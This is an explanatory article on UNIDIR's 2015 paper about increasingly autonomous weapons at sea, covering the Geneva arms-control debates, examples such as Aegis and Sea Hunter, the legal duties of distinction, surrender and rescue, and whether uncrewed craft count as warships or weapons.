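# UNIDIR's 2015 Paper on Weaponized Autonomous Technologies at Sea

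## The paper, its authors and the debate it entered

*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies in the Maritime Environment*, subtitled *Testing the Waters*, is an 11-page UNIDIR paper on weapons at sea that need less and less human control. UNIDIR published it in August 2015, when governments had only recently begun to discuss in Geneva what to do about such weapons. UNIDIR noted that experts expected the first fully autonomous weapons to appear at sea, because the sea looks "uncluttered" by civilians, but that policy-makers had given the sea little thought. UNIDIR deliberately raised many more questions than it answered.

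### UNIDIR and its project

UNIDIR is the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, in Geneva. The UN General Assembly founded it in 1980, after a French initiative in 1978, as an autonomous body within the UN that does independent research. Most of its money comes from voluntary contributions by member states, according to a short history by UNIDIR (2020). The paper carries the UN's name but is not UN policy. UNIDIR takes sole responsibility for the views in it and says that neither the UN nor the sponsors necessarily share them. The paper has no named individual author, and UNIDIR credits it in its catalogue to two of its own programmes, one on security and technology and one on conventional arms.

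The paper belongs to a project that UNIDIR launched in 2013 and at first planned to run for 18 months. The Netherlands and Switzerland funded the first paper in the series, and Canada, Germany and Ireland had joined them by the fourth, the maritime paper. UNIDIR described its purpose as giving policy-makers concepts to think with, "rather than offering specific policy recommendations", in *Considering the Drivers for the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2015), an invitation to a public event.

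UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* opened the series in May 2014 with the question of what states should discuss. A November 2014 paper covered "meaningful human control", roughly the idea that a person must keep a real say over the use of force, and a March 2015 paper covered ethics and social values.

The maritime paper grew out of an expert meeting on autonomy at sea. According to Monash University's *Second UNIDIR Expert Meeting on The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, the meeting took place in Geneva on 20 May 2014. UNIDIR names fifteen participants, among them the philosophers Rob Sparrow and Patrick Lin, and also thanks a retired navy captain, Eric Steinmyller, and several people who preferred to stay anonymous. It singles out one participant, the military ethicist George Lucas, for "substantive input" and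 for reviewing the text.

The paper also relies on Lucas for an important claim, that experts expect fully autonomous weapons to appear first at sea. UNIDIR supports this with a single footnote, which quotes an article by Lucas. In it, Lucas wrote that some of the most promising developments in military robotics would probably come on and under the water. His claim is milder, concerns robots in general, and represents the view of only one expert.

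### The talks in Geneva

UNIDIR wanted to inform a debate among the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty, in force since 1983, bans or restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its main text sets out how states join, and its five protocols contain the prohibitions. States can add protocols to cover new weapons of concern. The treaty had 120 parties in April 2015, according to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015), and 128 ten years later, according to the UN disarmament office's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2025).

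The members held their first two expert meetings on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in 2014 and 2015. A French ambassador chaired the first, from 13 to 16 May 2014, and a German ambassador chaired the second, from 13 to 17 April 2015. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of groups that want a ban, counted 87 states at the first and 90 at the second, an unusually high turnout for informal meetings.

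*Humanitarian arms control*, Boulanin and Grip's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes how participants in the 2014 session disagreed about what "autonomous" meant. France reserved the word for systems that need no human supervision. Sweden answered that automation and autonomy lie on a continuum, which makes any threshold between them hard to set. UNIDIR proposed focusing on the functions that worry people, such as choosing a target and deciding to use force, and leaving the labels for later.

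Austria, Germany and Sweden held that nobody should give a machine the right to use lethal force. The Czech Republic thought machines that outperformed people might reduce deaths in battle. Austria proposed a moratorium on testing and development. Spain called the proposal premature, and France opposed it because it feared a moratorium would hamper civilian research.

The only point everyone accepted was that these weapons must comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how wars are fought. Three of its duties recur throughout the debate. Distinction means attacking only military targets. Proportionality rules out an attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. The duty of precautions requires an attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. UNIDIR considers it beyond dispute that all three also apply at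 sea. But each requires a judgement about a particular situation, and a significant number of those present in 2014 doubted that a machine could make such judgements.

Kerstin Vignard of UNIDIR presented the maritime paper to this audience at a lunchtime event in the Palais des Nations on 11 November 2015, the day before the CCW's annual meeting opened. Delegates at that meeting agreed to hold a third expert meeting in April 2016, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015). Russia resisted anything more formal on the ground that the subject was still "virtual technology" without working models. UNIDIR had just described the technologies at sea as "well advanced, not futuristic scenarios", but this conflicts with Russia's claim less than it seems to, because Russia meant finished autonomous weapons and UNIDIR meant a much wider class of machines.

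### What "increasingly autonomous" means

An armed boat guarding a harbour mouth could be remotely operated, automated or autonomous. If a sailor ashore watches its camera, steers it and fires the gun, the boat is remotely operated. An automated boat might follow a fixed patrol line and sound a siren whenever its radar detects anything longer than ten metres. Someone wrote that rule beforehand, and the same input always produces the same response. An autonomous boat is given only a goal, to keep intruders out. It plans its own route, works out which approaching craft count as intruders and, if its designers have allowed it, opens fire.

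Most real systems mix these. The boat might find its own way around the harbour while a person decides when to fire, or a person might steer it remotely while it aims by itself. This is why UNIDIR insisted in 2014 that autonomy belongs to functions, not objects, and that the sensible question about any machine is "Autonomous in relation to what function?" Far more people object to a boat that selects targets than to one that navigates alone. Other factors matter too, including how predictable the machine is, how often it can communicate with its operators, how good its sensors are and whether something confines it to a known area.

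The phrase "increasingly autonomous technologies" follows from this view. The word "increasingly" avoids a dispute over where autonomy starts. It also fit the systems then in service, which UNIDIR judged to be towards the remote-controlled and automated end of the spectrum. UNIDIR chose "technologies" as the broadest word available. In the maritime paper it covers single machines, systems of machines, and the know-how for designing, organising and operating them. Because the term includes both survey robots and missile defence systems, readers have to check which of them a given concern applies to.

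### Why navies want autonomy

UNIDIR names four drivers of autonomy at sea, and only the last is peculiar to the sea. First, the environment is harsh, with storms, currents, cold and crushing pressure, and the areas to watch are enormous. Second, crews and fuel are expensive on long voyages. Third, people tire of, or cannot endure, certain jobs, such as very long submarine missions. Fourth, communication under water is difficult or impossible, so a machine must operate largely by itself. GPS does not work there either, so most underwater vehicles need some autonomy to know where they are. Autonomy also helps with secrecy, because a submarine drone that never transmits is harder to find.

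The argument from cost is the weakest of the four, and UNIDIR itself came to treat it that way. For the November 2015 event, it scheduled Alexandre Vautravers, a participant in the 2014 maritime meeting, to speak on whether the economic assumptions were correct. UNIDIR pointed out in the invitation that a navy that needs fewer mechanics may need more software developers, so the number of staff might not fall at all, and that private firms also want these developers and can pay them well.

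### The systems UNIDIR cites

The oldest of its main examples is Aegis, the air and missile defence system on American warships. UNIDIR describes such systems as programmed to detect, track and engage targets that match stored signatures, and says they have been used at sea for more than three decades. Their appeal is speed, because a missile closing on a ship at over a thousand miles an hour leaves little time for human reflexes, as Defense One writes in *Will Subdrones Cause World War III?*, its article on the paper. UNIDIR calls Aegis "highly automated", while Defense One counts it among the Navy's autonomous weapons, so the French and Swedish disagreement over terms already applies to equipment in service. UNIDIR adds that Aegis has since been deployed on land, and takes this as a sign that what navies accept at sea may spread ashore.

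Autonomous underwater vehicles were first used for mine warfare in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, when they searched for mines in the harbour of Umm Qasr. Nothing in UNIDIR's account suggests that they attacked anything, and the case is more relevant to navigation than to weapons.

A more relevant example is the "swarm" of 13 uncrewed escort boats that the US Office of Naval Research tested on the James River in Virginia in 2014. According to Defense One, they manoeuvred together to shield a ship from hostile boats with almost no human direction. UNIDIR comments that such a swarm can hold a defensive posture and still have the means to attack. It cites an article about the test by the reporter Sydney Freedberg, published under a headline about who pulls the trigger.

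The fourth example was a 132-foot uncrewed ship that was still being built in 2015. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, wanted it to follow quiet diesel-electric submarines for months at a time. UNIDIR calls the programme Sea Hunter, though it calls the prototype "Sea Wolf" in a footnote, apparently by mistake. The ship would have to obey the rules of navigation, keep itself running and cope with what DARPA called "autonomous interactions with an intelligent adversary". UNIDIR expected some readers to wonder whether those interactions might include shooting.

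Older precedents fill out the list, chiefly naval mines and CAPTOR, a moored device that releases a torpedo when it hears a matching submarine.

### Directive 3000.09 and what became of Sea Hunter

UNIDIR responded to the worry about shooting by pointing to a US rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 of November 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an authorised operator has already selected. UNIDIR cites the clause that permits semi-autonomous weapons, implying that an armed Sea Hunter would have to be one.

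This is less reassuring than it first appears, because a clause that permits one class of weapon does not forbid the other. In November 2015, according to Reaching Critical Will, the United States told the CCW that its position neither encouraged nor prohibited the further development of lethal autonomous weapons. The department can also rewrite the directive, which is its own policy.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 directive on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the new version grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but imposed no major new limits. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining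 Autonomy* (2026). Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described the memorandum as a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails on military AI. The deadline passed in early September 2026, and it is unclear whether the department met it.

UNIDIR's other point about the directive has held up better. The paper credited the United States with at least publishing its rule, when few other states had disclosed their intentions. But according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

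Sea Hunter was built, and DARPA and the Office of Naval Research later handed it to the Navy. In January 2026 a Navy captain, Garrett Miller, announced that Sea Hunter and its sister ship Seahawk would no longer be experimental and would deploy that year, according to Military Times' *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (2026). By the summer Seahawk was sailing with the carrier group of the USS *Theodore Roosevelt*. Sea Hunter took part in RIMPAC, a large multinational exercise in the Pacific, and sailed autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego, according to Ocean News' *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC* (2026).

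The U.S. Navy describes both ships as sensor platforms that extend the view of crewed vessels and help hunt submarines. This role is close to what DARPA intended, and it leaves the decision to fire to someone else. The ships may have few direct successors. Testifying for the Navy before the Senate Armed Services Committee, Gassler said the Navy would now buy medium-sized uncrewed vessels on a competitive market instead of paying for more prototypes.

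### The press in 2015

The paper got a little attention in the defence and technology press. Defense One covered it in September 2015, focusing largely on the Arctic, where melting ice and rival claims to the seabed seemed to make armed robots especially dangerous. It observed that the paper "makes no clear recommendations" beyond asking whether autonomous technologies at sea require new categories, concepts and rules, and answered that they clearly do. The observation is fair, but the paper shouldn't be faulted for this, because UNIDIR had ruled out specific recommendations when it set up the project. Defense One's observation also omits the paper's many other questions, including whether states should ban nuclear-powered autonomous craft before anyone builds them.

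Popular Science's *Autonomous Underwater Robots Could Cause Deadly Accidents, Warns UN Think Tank* drew on Defense One and went further. It referred to "the UN's biggest concern", although UNIDIR's disclaimer rules out attributing the paper's views to the UN. It also used the Iranian airliner that an American warship shot down over the Persian Gulf in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, as an example of what can go wrong with Aegis. The UNIDIR paper does not mention the airliner.

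## Is the sea a low-risk place to start?

The argument for starting at sea is roughly that few civilians live or work there, and that military vessels are easier to recognise than fighters on land. On this view, an autonomous weapon is unlikely to hit the wrong target, so navies can develop, test and deploy one at sea with little danger to outsiders. UNIDIR attributes this view to "some" without naming anyone who holds all of it. It accepts much of the first two claims but warns policy-makers against relying on them.

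### How empty the sea is

UNIDIR concedes that most of the sea contains neither people nor objects, but argues that this average is misleading. It compares the sea to outer space, which is almost entirely empty, yet satellites crowd into low-Earth and geosynchronous orbits because those are the useful places. Navies likewise have little reason to fight over empty water.

Shipping figures support both answers to this question. According to *Waging warfare at sea* (Zeith, 2026), by a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the world's merchant fleet had about 112,500 vessels of at least 100 gross tons and some two million seafarers at the start of 2025, and fishing fleets employed several million more people. If the merchant ships were spread evenly over the oceans, each would have more than 3,000 square kilometres to itself. But they carry about 80% of world trade,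 so they converge on ports, straits and canals.

UNIDIR named several places to watch: the Red Sea, where prospectors were exploring the seabed for minerals; the waters around disputed islands in the South and East China Seas; and the Arctic, which UNIDIR says holds an eighth of the world's oil and a quarter of its gas. In December 2014 Denmark claimed 900,000 square kilometres of Arctic seabed, probably in conflict with Russian and Canadian claims. UNIDIR groups all these waters as "crowded or contested", but crowding and rivalry are separate problems. A weapon in the Red Sea would meet many ships that it must not attack, while one in the Arctic would meet few ships but could start a wider conflict by hitting the wrong one.

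The Red Sea was a good choice, because the Houthis in Yemen have attacked commercial ships there with small boats, drones and missiles, and have driven much of the traffic onto the longer route around the Cape of Good Hope, according to the *5th Maritime Security Proceedings* (2026) from MARSEC COE, a NATO-affiliated centre. Ships have been attacked in other busy waters too. In mid-November 2026, unidentified drones set fire to three civilian vessels in the Black Sea, according to Militarnyi's *Drones Strike Three Civilian Vessels Off Romania’s Coast* (2026). Days later, drones attacked a Russian cargo ship and a Russian railway ferry in the Baltic, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Ferry Ambal Attacked in the Baltic Sea on November 21* (2026). These attacks suggest that civilians will be present where navies fight, though none is evidence that an autonomous weapon mistook a target.

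UNIDIR added that uncrewed craft would make the sea more crowded. By November 2026, uncrewed craft were fighting each other. Zoria (2026) reports in *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud* that one Ukrainian type, the Sargan 3000, had beaten two Russian sea drones. A catalogue of vessels compiled in 2015 would not include either side's boats.

The rules also vary by area of sea. Coastal states control a territorial sea, usually 12 nautical miles wide, and have narrower rights over an exclusive economic zone that can extend to 200. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, a study of the ethics of armed robots at sea, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) report one lawyer's view that underwater drones may move freely on the high seas and in economic zones, provided they show due regard for other vessels and do not threaten the coastal state. In a territorial sea, on this view, they must surface,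 show lights and make sound signals. An underwater drone would therefore have to detect when it had entered a territorial sea, even though GPS does not work underwater.

### Recognising a ship by its sound

UNIDIR accepts that navies can already tell enemy warships from protected vessels on the high seas with a high degree of certainty. Under water they do this mainly by listening to the noise of a ship's propeller, engines and pumps. A five-bladed propeller that turns twice a second, for instance, produces ten pulses a second, and the machinery adds tones of its own. Software separates the frequencies picked up by an underwater microphone and compares the pattern, the ship's acoustic signature, with a catalogue of recordings. A close match indicates the type of ship, and the sound also gives clues to its speed and direction.

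The method works only if the ship still sounds like its recording. UNIDIR notes in a footnote that signatures change as a ship's parts wear out or when it is refitted. It also doubts that recognition would remain as reliable where many objects operate in the same water, or if new craft appear faster than anyone can record them.

Once a weapon is in the water, its catalogue of signatures also resembles the traffic overhead less and less over time, unless someone can update it. Nobody updates the signatures in CAPTOR, a moored torpedo launcher, after it is in place.

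Some of these failures are much more dangerous than others. A weapon that requires a very close sound match will usually not attack a ship whose sound has changed, so the navy misses a target but no bystander dies. The danger grows if designers allow looser matches to catch refitted enemy ships, because more unrelated ships will then match too.

Machine learning makes this harder to manage. According to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident but wrong outputs in another, and operators cannot consistently spot the errors in real time. UNIDIR's paper discusses stored signatures but not this kind of failure.

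### The case for starting at sea

Sparrow and Lucas, two of UNIDIR's advisers, make the best case for the view it questioned, that the sea is a low-risk place to start. They argue that vessels in wartime divide "more or less naturally" into those that are fighting and those that are not. A warship cannot hide among civilians as easily as a guerrilla can. Sonar and radar are better at separating military from civilian vessels than cameras and laser scanners are at sorting targets on land. The sea also has few types of terrain, and a surface vessel moves in only two dimensions.

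The argument that the sea is a low-risk place to start is strongest under water. Few civilian submarines have the tonnage or acoustic signature of a military one, and those that exist mostly work around oil rigs and seabed cables. A large submarine in the open ocean is almost certainly a naval vessel.

Sparrow and Lucas make a similar argument about proportionality. If fewer civilians are near a target, commanders less often have to weigh civilian deaths against military gain. Naval battles also involve fewer units with fewer options, so a computer might plausibly estimate the military value of an attack.

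Autonomous weapons may also be easier to use lawfully at sea. According to McLaughlin, in *Some current (and enduring) challenges*, targeting rules at sea are mainly about platforms, meaning ships and aircraft, and whether an individual civilian has joined the fighting matters much less than on land. A naval commander usually has to judge one ship, while a soldier in a town may have to judge each person by conduct, clothing and context. If distinction is the main obstacle to autonomous weapons, this is a serious reason to think naval warfare suits them better than land warfare does.

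Some scholars go further and argue that the rules themselves are more lenient at sea. Zeith reports that the ICRC rejects this and that several states opposed it in a recent consultation. Their objection does not refute the narrower claim that a machine could obey equally strict rules more easily at sea. But it does show that UNIDIR's statement that the basic rules "undisputedly apply" left much unsettled, since states and scholars still disagree about how to apply them to merchant ships, their cargo and their crews.

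Sparrow and Lucas conclude that if robots can ever manage distinction anywhere, they will manage it at sea. They do not conclude that the risk there is low, since robots may never manage it at all. They also point out that the sea has no front lines or landmarks to keep civilians away from the fighting, and that merchant ships and ferries keep sailing in wartime. Wind, waves and tides also scatter the debris of battle, which makes environmental damage very hard to predict. The two disagree about proportionality in general. Sparrow thinks it requires an understanding of the world that machines will lack for the foreseeable future, while Lucas thinks machines might come to judge it better than people.

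Even an autonomous weapon that never made a mistake could do harm by deterring shipping. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that shipowners might avoid any waters where such weapons were known to operate. Freedom of navigation would then have little practical value there. Shipowners readily diverted ships from the Red Sea, but they were responding to real attacks, not to a remote chance of one.

### Neutral warships and merchant ships

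A weapon that has correctly identified a warship must also determine its nationality. Sparrow and Lucas count this among the hard cases for distinction, because a neutral state's navy may be in the same waters. Sometimes the enemy's ships have a distinctive radar or acoustic profile, which solves the problem, but different navies can also operate the same design. Russia has sold Kilo-class submarines to China, India, Iran, Algeria and Vietnam, so a signature that identifies a submarine as Kilo-class does not show which country it belongs to.

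This weakens what seemed to be the strongest part of the argument. The scarcity of civilian submarines protects civilians, but not the crew of a neutral submarine. To identify a neutral submarine, a weapon would have to assess its past movements and apparent intentions. Sparrow and Lucas consider it an open question whether computers will ever do this well enough. They mention a simple remedy, which is to let the weapon attack only vessels that are firing. That would make it much less useful for surprise strikes or for closing off an area, which are among the main reasons to want one.

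A merchant ship poses the opposite problem, because its identity may be obvious even when it is unclear whether the ship is a lawful target. It can become one by making an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, for instance by carrying troops, but it sounds the same whether it is carrying grain or missiles.

The traditional law dealt with this uncertainty by favouring capture over destruction. A warship could stop and search a merchant vessel. If the vessel refused, the warship had to increase force by stages, beginning with warning shots, and could sink the vessel only if it persistently refused to stop or actively resisted. These rules depend on a boarding party, which an uncrewed craft does not have. They are also hard for crewed warships to apply, because the size of modern container ships, as Zeith observes, seems to make a search at sea practically impossible.

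A recent Ukrainian strike shows what such a decision requires. On 22 November 2026 Ukrainian naval drones struck the Russian cargo ship *Angara* off Libya, and President Zelensky said that Russia had been using it to transport weapons, according to Rannou (2026), in *'No safe routes'*. Establishing that takes intelligence about the ship's owners, cargo and earlier voyages, which a drone's camera or microphone could not have provided. A navy could give a drone the name and description of one ship, but a person would then have selected the target, and the weapon would be only semi-autonomous by the American definition.

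Sparrow and Lucas also consider having the machine consult a human supervisor whenever the risk of a wrong attack passes some threshold. The machine would then have to estimate its own uncertainty correctly, which may be no easier than identifying the ship.

### Spread to land, and imitation

UNIDIR was also concerned that if trials at sea went well and people came to accept a system there, armed forces might use it in other settings, as they have already done with Aegis. Its purpose might change too. States first used aerial drones for surveillance and began arming them within years.

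A good record at sea would be poor evidence for using the same weapon on land. The argument for starting at sea is that the sea is easier, and the easier it is, the less success there shows about how the weapon would perform in a city. ARI's warning about algorithms that leave the environment they were trained in applies here. UNIDIR also cites a relevant rule from the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states that have joined it to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". A weapon that passed such a review for the open ocean would need another before anyone used it in a town.

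UNIDIR expected that once one state deployed autonomous weapons, others would follow, some with less precise versions they had developed themselves or copied from a captured weapon. It warned that debating only the most advanced systems could create a false sense of security. Copying a torpedo and its microphones would not give a state the large, current catalogue of the world's ships that signature recognition requires, and without that catalogue the copy would be far more dangerous than the original.

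The clearest spread so far has been of armed sea drones in general. MARSEC COE's proceedings describe the Russia-Ukraine war as the first international armed conflict in which uncrewed maritime systems carried out offensive strikes. Both sides have used these systems.

### Did autonomous weapons appear first at sea?

Ukraine has the most extensive record with armed sea drones. In October 2022 its drones reportedly damaged the minesweeper *Ivan Golubets* and the frigate *Admiral Makarov* at Sevastopol, according to *From technology to law*, a legal study of sea drones. In 2024 Ukraine's Magura V5 boats reportedly sank the corvette *Ivanovets*, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* and the patrol ship *Sergey Kotov*. In 2025 the press reported that Magura boats had shot down a Mi-8 helicopter and a Su-30SM fighter, the first such shootdowns by sea drones.

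The campaign grew in 2026. Zoria reports that a Sargan 3000 sank the patrol ship *Izumrud* in July. Seven drones sank the corvette *Merkury*, which had entered service only in 2023, in the November operation off Libya. *Beyond the Black Sea*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, counts five Russian military-linked vessels hit in 12 days between the Baltic and the Mediterranean.

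These are major successes for uncrewed boats, but no one has shown that they are successes for autonomous weapons. The first A in "Magura" stands for "autonomous", yet the 2025 *Newport Manual*, a guide to the law of naval warfare, describes the explosive boats that both sides use as "remotely controlled". *From technology to law* adds that in publicly known development of sea drones, a person either makes the decisions or supervises them and can veto them, though secret programmes may differ. Rannou's account of the *Merkury* attack does not cover how the drones were controlled.

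A better-documented candidate is Russia's Lancet, an aerial drone that searches for a target and crashes into it. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), the Lancet reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting and has been widely used in Ukraine. The same paper includes land among the domains where militaries have demonstrated or deployed AI that makes targeting or coordination decisions. Because that claim also covers demonstrations and planning software, it does not establish that a ground robot has chosen its own targets in combat.

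Whether the prediction failed depends on what counts as fully autonomous. If a weapon only has to attack without further human action, CAPTOR qualifies, as Sparrow and Lucas more or less accept. Versions of it have been in service since 1979, decades before UNIDIR heard the prediction. If "fully autonomous" means a mobile machine that finds and chooses targets in a changing scene, the public evidence up to late 2026 suggests that weapons in the air are ahead of those at sea. Lucas's own forecast about military robots at sea was milder and has held up well.

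The Ukrainian record also tests only part of the prediction. The best-known weapons in it are surface boats, which can stay in radio contact, so their operators lose little by keeping control. There are far stronger reasons to let a submarine drone act alone, and outsiders are far less likely to see it do so.

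## Vessel or weapon?

When a crewed submarine fires a torpedo, the law treats the submarine as a vessel and the torpedo as a weapon. The vessel has duties towards other ships and people in the water, while the people who fire the torpedo are responsible for what it does. An armed submarine with nobody on board could be a vessel or a weapon, and UNIDIR calls the distinction "crucial" because different rules and responsibilities apply to each.

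Most of those rules concern vessels. Sparrow and Lucas explain that a ship's company acts together, so outsiders often cannot tell the captain's intentions from the crew's, and an enemy can rarely attack some of the people on board without endangering the rest. Neither point applies to a craft with no one on board, so "vessel" may be a poor category for it.

UNIDIR also saw a bigger problem, suggesting that autonomy at sea could blur the lines between vessel, weapon and sailor. Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, had already warned that it might one day blur the line between weapon and soldier. For example, a boat full of explosives could find its own way into a harbour, choose a ship and ram it, doing the work of a vessel, a warhead and a sailor. This possibility led UNIDIR to ask about new categories and rules.

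### The duties of a vessel

UNIDIR lists three duties that would be hard for a machine. After a battle, a vessel must search for and help the wounded, sick and shipwrecked. It must also look for people the enemy reports missing, and it must spare an enemy ship that has signalled its surrender.

UNIDIR doubts that armed autonomous craft could fulfil the first two duties, because navies are unlikely to design them for rescue. Such craft would need room and equipment for survivors, which would remove some of the advantages of having no crew. The third duty is technically difficult because ships can signal surrender in several ways, including flags, lights and a change in how they manoeuvre, and sensors may miss these signals. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that warships might one day carry a "surrender beacon" that machines could recognise.

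The doubt about rescue is somewhat overstated. Sparrow and Lucas point out that a craft could help without taking anyone on board, by releasing inflatable life rafts or a beacon that draws other ships to the spot. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare*, a 2025 UNIDIR study by García García, Grand-Clément and Holtom, also lists search and rescue among the advertised uses of some newer uncrewed craft. But a submarine that released a beacon might give away its own position, so navies would have a strong reason not to fit one.

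UNIDIR also places the rescue duty on the vessel, whereas Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 places it on the parties to the conflict, who must take all possible measures after each engagement to find and collect survivors. The ICRC's *The humanity compass* (2025) likewise describes protecting the shipwrecked as an obligation of the belligerents. A navy could therefore send a crewed ship or a helicopter after its drone had attacked, and could not escape the duty by calling the drone a weapon. Rescue would be difficult, however, if the drone attacked hundreds of miles from any crewed ship. *Naval robots and rescue* (2017), by Sparrow and others, describes uncrewed naval systems as a "profound challenge" to the existing rules on survivors.

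A vessel must also leave alone neutral ships, hospital ships and ships carrying civilians. UNIDIR says that under certain conditions a state can shift responsibility for avoiding harm to uninvolved ships by declaring an exclusion zone. That would help a navy whose machines cannot tell ships apart, but the shift is limited at best. According to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), Russia's exclusion zone in the Black Sea did not release it from the duty to spare civilian and neutral ships in it.

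### If it is a weapon

Calling the craft a weapon makes clear that people deploy it and are responsible for its use. International humanitarian law (IHL) still binds those people, so the doubts about a machine's judgement remain.

UNIDIR adds that the weapon must respect freedom of navigation on the high seas. It compares the weapon to drifting mines, which states strictly regulate, largely because the mines endanger shipping, and asks whether people would see an autonomous weapon as much less likely to go off by accident.

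### A ship that surrenders after the launch

Suppose a navy sends an armed underwater craft at dawn to sink an enemy frigate. At noon the frigate stops and signals its surrender. An hour later the craft arrives and sinks the frigate.

If the craft is a weapon, Sparrow and Lucas would compare it to a torpedo from a crewed submarine. If a ship surrenders after the torpedo is in the water, destroying the ship is "a tragedy but not a crime". The officer acted lawfully as long as he or she did not know at dawn that the frigate had surrendered. If the craft is a vessel, they would compare it to a warship that fires on an enemy that has clearly surrendered, which is a war crime. No one could then lawfully send the craft out unless it could recognise surrender. Sparrow and Lucas apply the same reasoning to a ship too badly damaged to fight, which may be unable to signal.

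The machine and the deaths are the same whether the craft is called a vessel or a weapon, which is a good reason not to let the label settle the matter. The comparison with a torpedo is persuasive because a torpedo runs for minutes, and few ships surrender in that time. Sparrow and Lucas concede that a delay of days might make them less confident in the comparison. An officer who sends a craft out for a month can foresee that a target may surrender and that the craft will not notice, so it is hard to excuse the result as bad luck under either label.

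### Why an empty craft may owe more

A captain need not attempt a rescue that would seriously endanger the ship and those on board, which is why the duty to rescue applies only after an engagement. The duty of precautions has a similar limit, because what is feasible depends partly on the danger to the attackers.

Sparrow and Lucas point out that these limits are much weaker when there is no crew to endanger. An uncrewed submarine might have to release sensor buoys, use active sonar or even surface to check a target, even though each would reveal its position. It might also have to wait for a person to approve the attack. On the strictest version of this argument, fully autonomous attacks would be unethical. An uncrewed craft that could help survivors might have to do so even during a battle.

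Navies can argue that a precaution likely to destroy the craft is not "feasible", even with nobody on board. They can also argue that lives are at stake, because other forces may depend on the craft to complete its mission. The second argument is better, but it works only where someone does depend on the craft. Sparrow and Lucas expect it to be hard to persuade other countries to put a machine's safety above the lives of people in the water.

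The argument about rescue also creates a bad incentive. Sparrow and Lucas note that nobody thinks cruise missiles are unlawful because they cannot pick up survivors, and that small "smart" torpedoes would probably be excused too. If only craft capable of rescue have to attempt it, a navy can avoid the burden by building craft that cannot perform rescues. Sparrow and Lucas respond that larger armed craft perhaps ought to carry some rescue equipment, and that deploying them without it might be unethical.

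### The four conditions for a warship

Being a vessel is not enough to give a craft the right to fight. That right belongs to warships, and later writers have therefore concentrated on a narrower question than UNIDIR's. Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea sets four conditions for a warship:

1. It is a ship.
2. It belongs to a state's armed forces and bears the external marks of its nationality.
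3. A commissioned officer on the official service list commands it.
4. Its crew is under regular armed forces discipline.

These conditions come from the effort to distinguish navies from privateers, private ships that governments licensed to plunder. States abolished privateering in 1856. In 1907 they agreed on conditions for turning merchant ships into warships, and the law of the sea treaties of 1958 and 1982 adopted the definition with few changes.

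*From technology to law* tests sea drones against each condition. A drone can meet the first, because no general definition of a ship requires people on board, and the second by flying a naval flag. It meets the third if an officer commands it remotely, but a fully autonomous drone does not, since software cannot hold a commission. On this reading, the fourth condition requires a crew on board, so every uncrewed drone fails it and must count as a weapon.

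The US Navy takes the opposite view. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) explains that an uncrewed craft can be a warship if its officer and crew control it "by remote or other means". The head of the Navy decides which craft receive that status. The 2025 Newport Manual goes further, holding that a vessel operating independently of human decisions may still have a commander and crew who serve ashore or on another ship.

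These two documents are not independent, because the Stockton Center at the US Naval War College worked on the handbook and published the manual. But the manual's original authors included experts from Germany, Australia, Japan, India and Britain.

Nasu and Letts (2020), in *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, take no side, although Letts later helped write the first edition of the Newport Manual. They accept that a plain reading of Article 29 seems to exclude uncrewed craft, but they find no evidence that the drafters of 1907 intended this, since nobody then imagined a warship without people. They think the answer will depend on what states do and whether other states accept it.

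The case for remote crews is fairly good. If the crew requirement was meant to keep private raiders out of naval war, uniformed operators ashore serve that purpose as well as sailors on deck. *From technology to law* allows the officer to be elsewhere, but doesn't give a strong enough reason for insisting that the crew be on board. The argument is much weaker for a craft that makes its own decisions, the kind that most worried UNIDIR, because a "crew" that neither steers it nor decides when it fires has little to do with how it behaves.

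State practice has not yet settled the dispute. Australia classifies remote and autonomous systems as "naval vessels", a broader category than warships. Ukraine usually calls its Magura boats drones or weapons, and *From technology to law* found no public evidence that Ukraine had registered them as ships.

### Torpedo, mine or something else

Even those who accept that warships can be crewed remotely do not count every craft as a warship. The Newport Manual classifies as weapons the expendable explosive boats that Russia and Ukraine use. *From technology to law* objects that Article 29 does not mention expendability, and that the manual does not explain whether expendability was the reason for the classification. The objection is fair, but the classification is sensible, because a boat built to blow up on its first mission is much more like a torpedo than a frigate.

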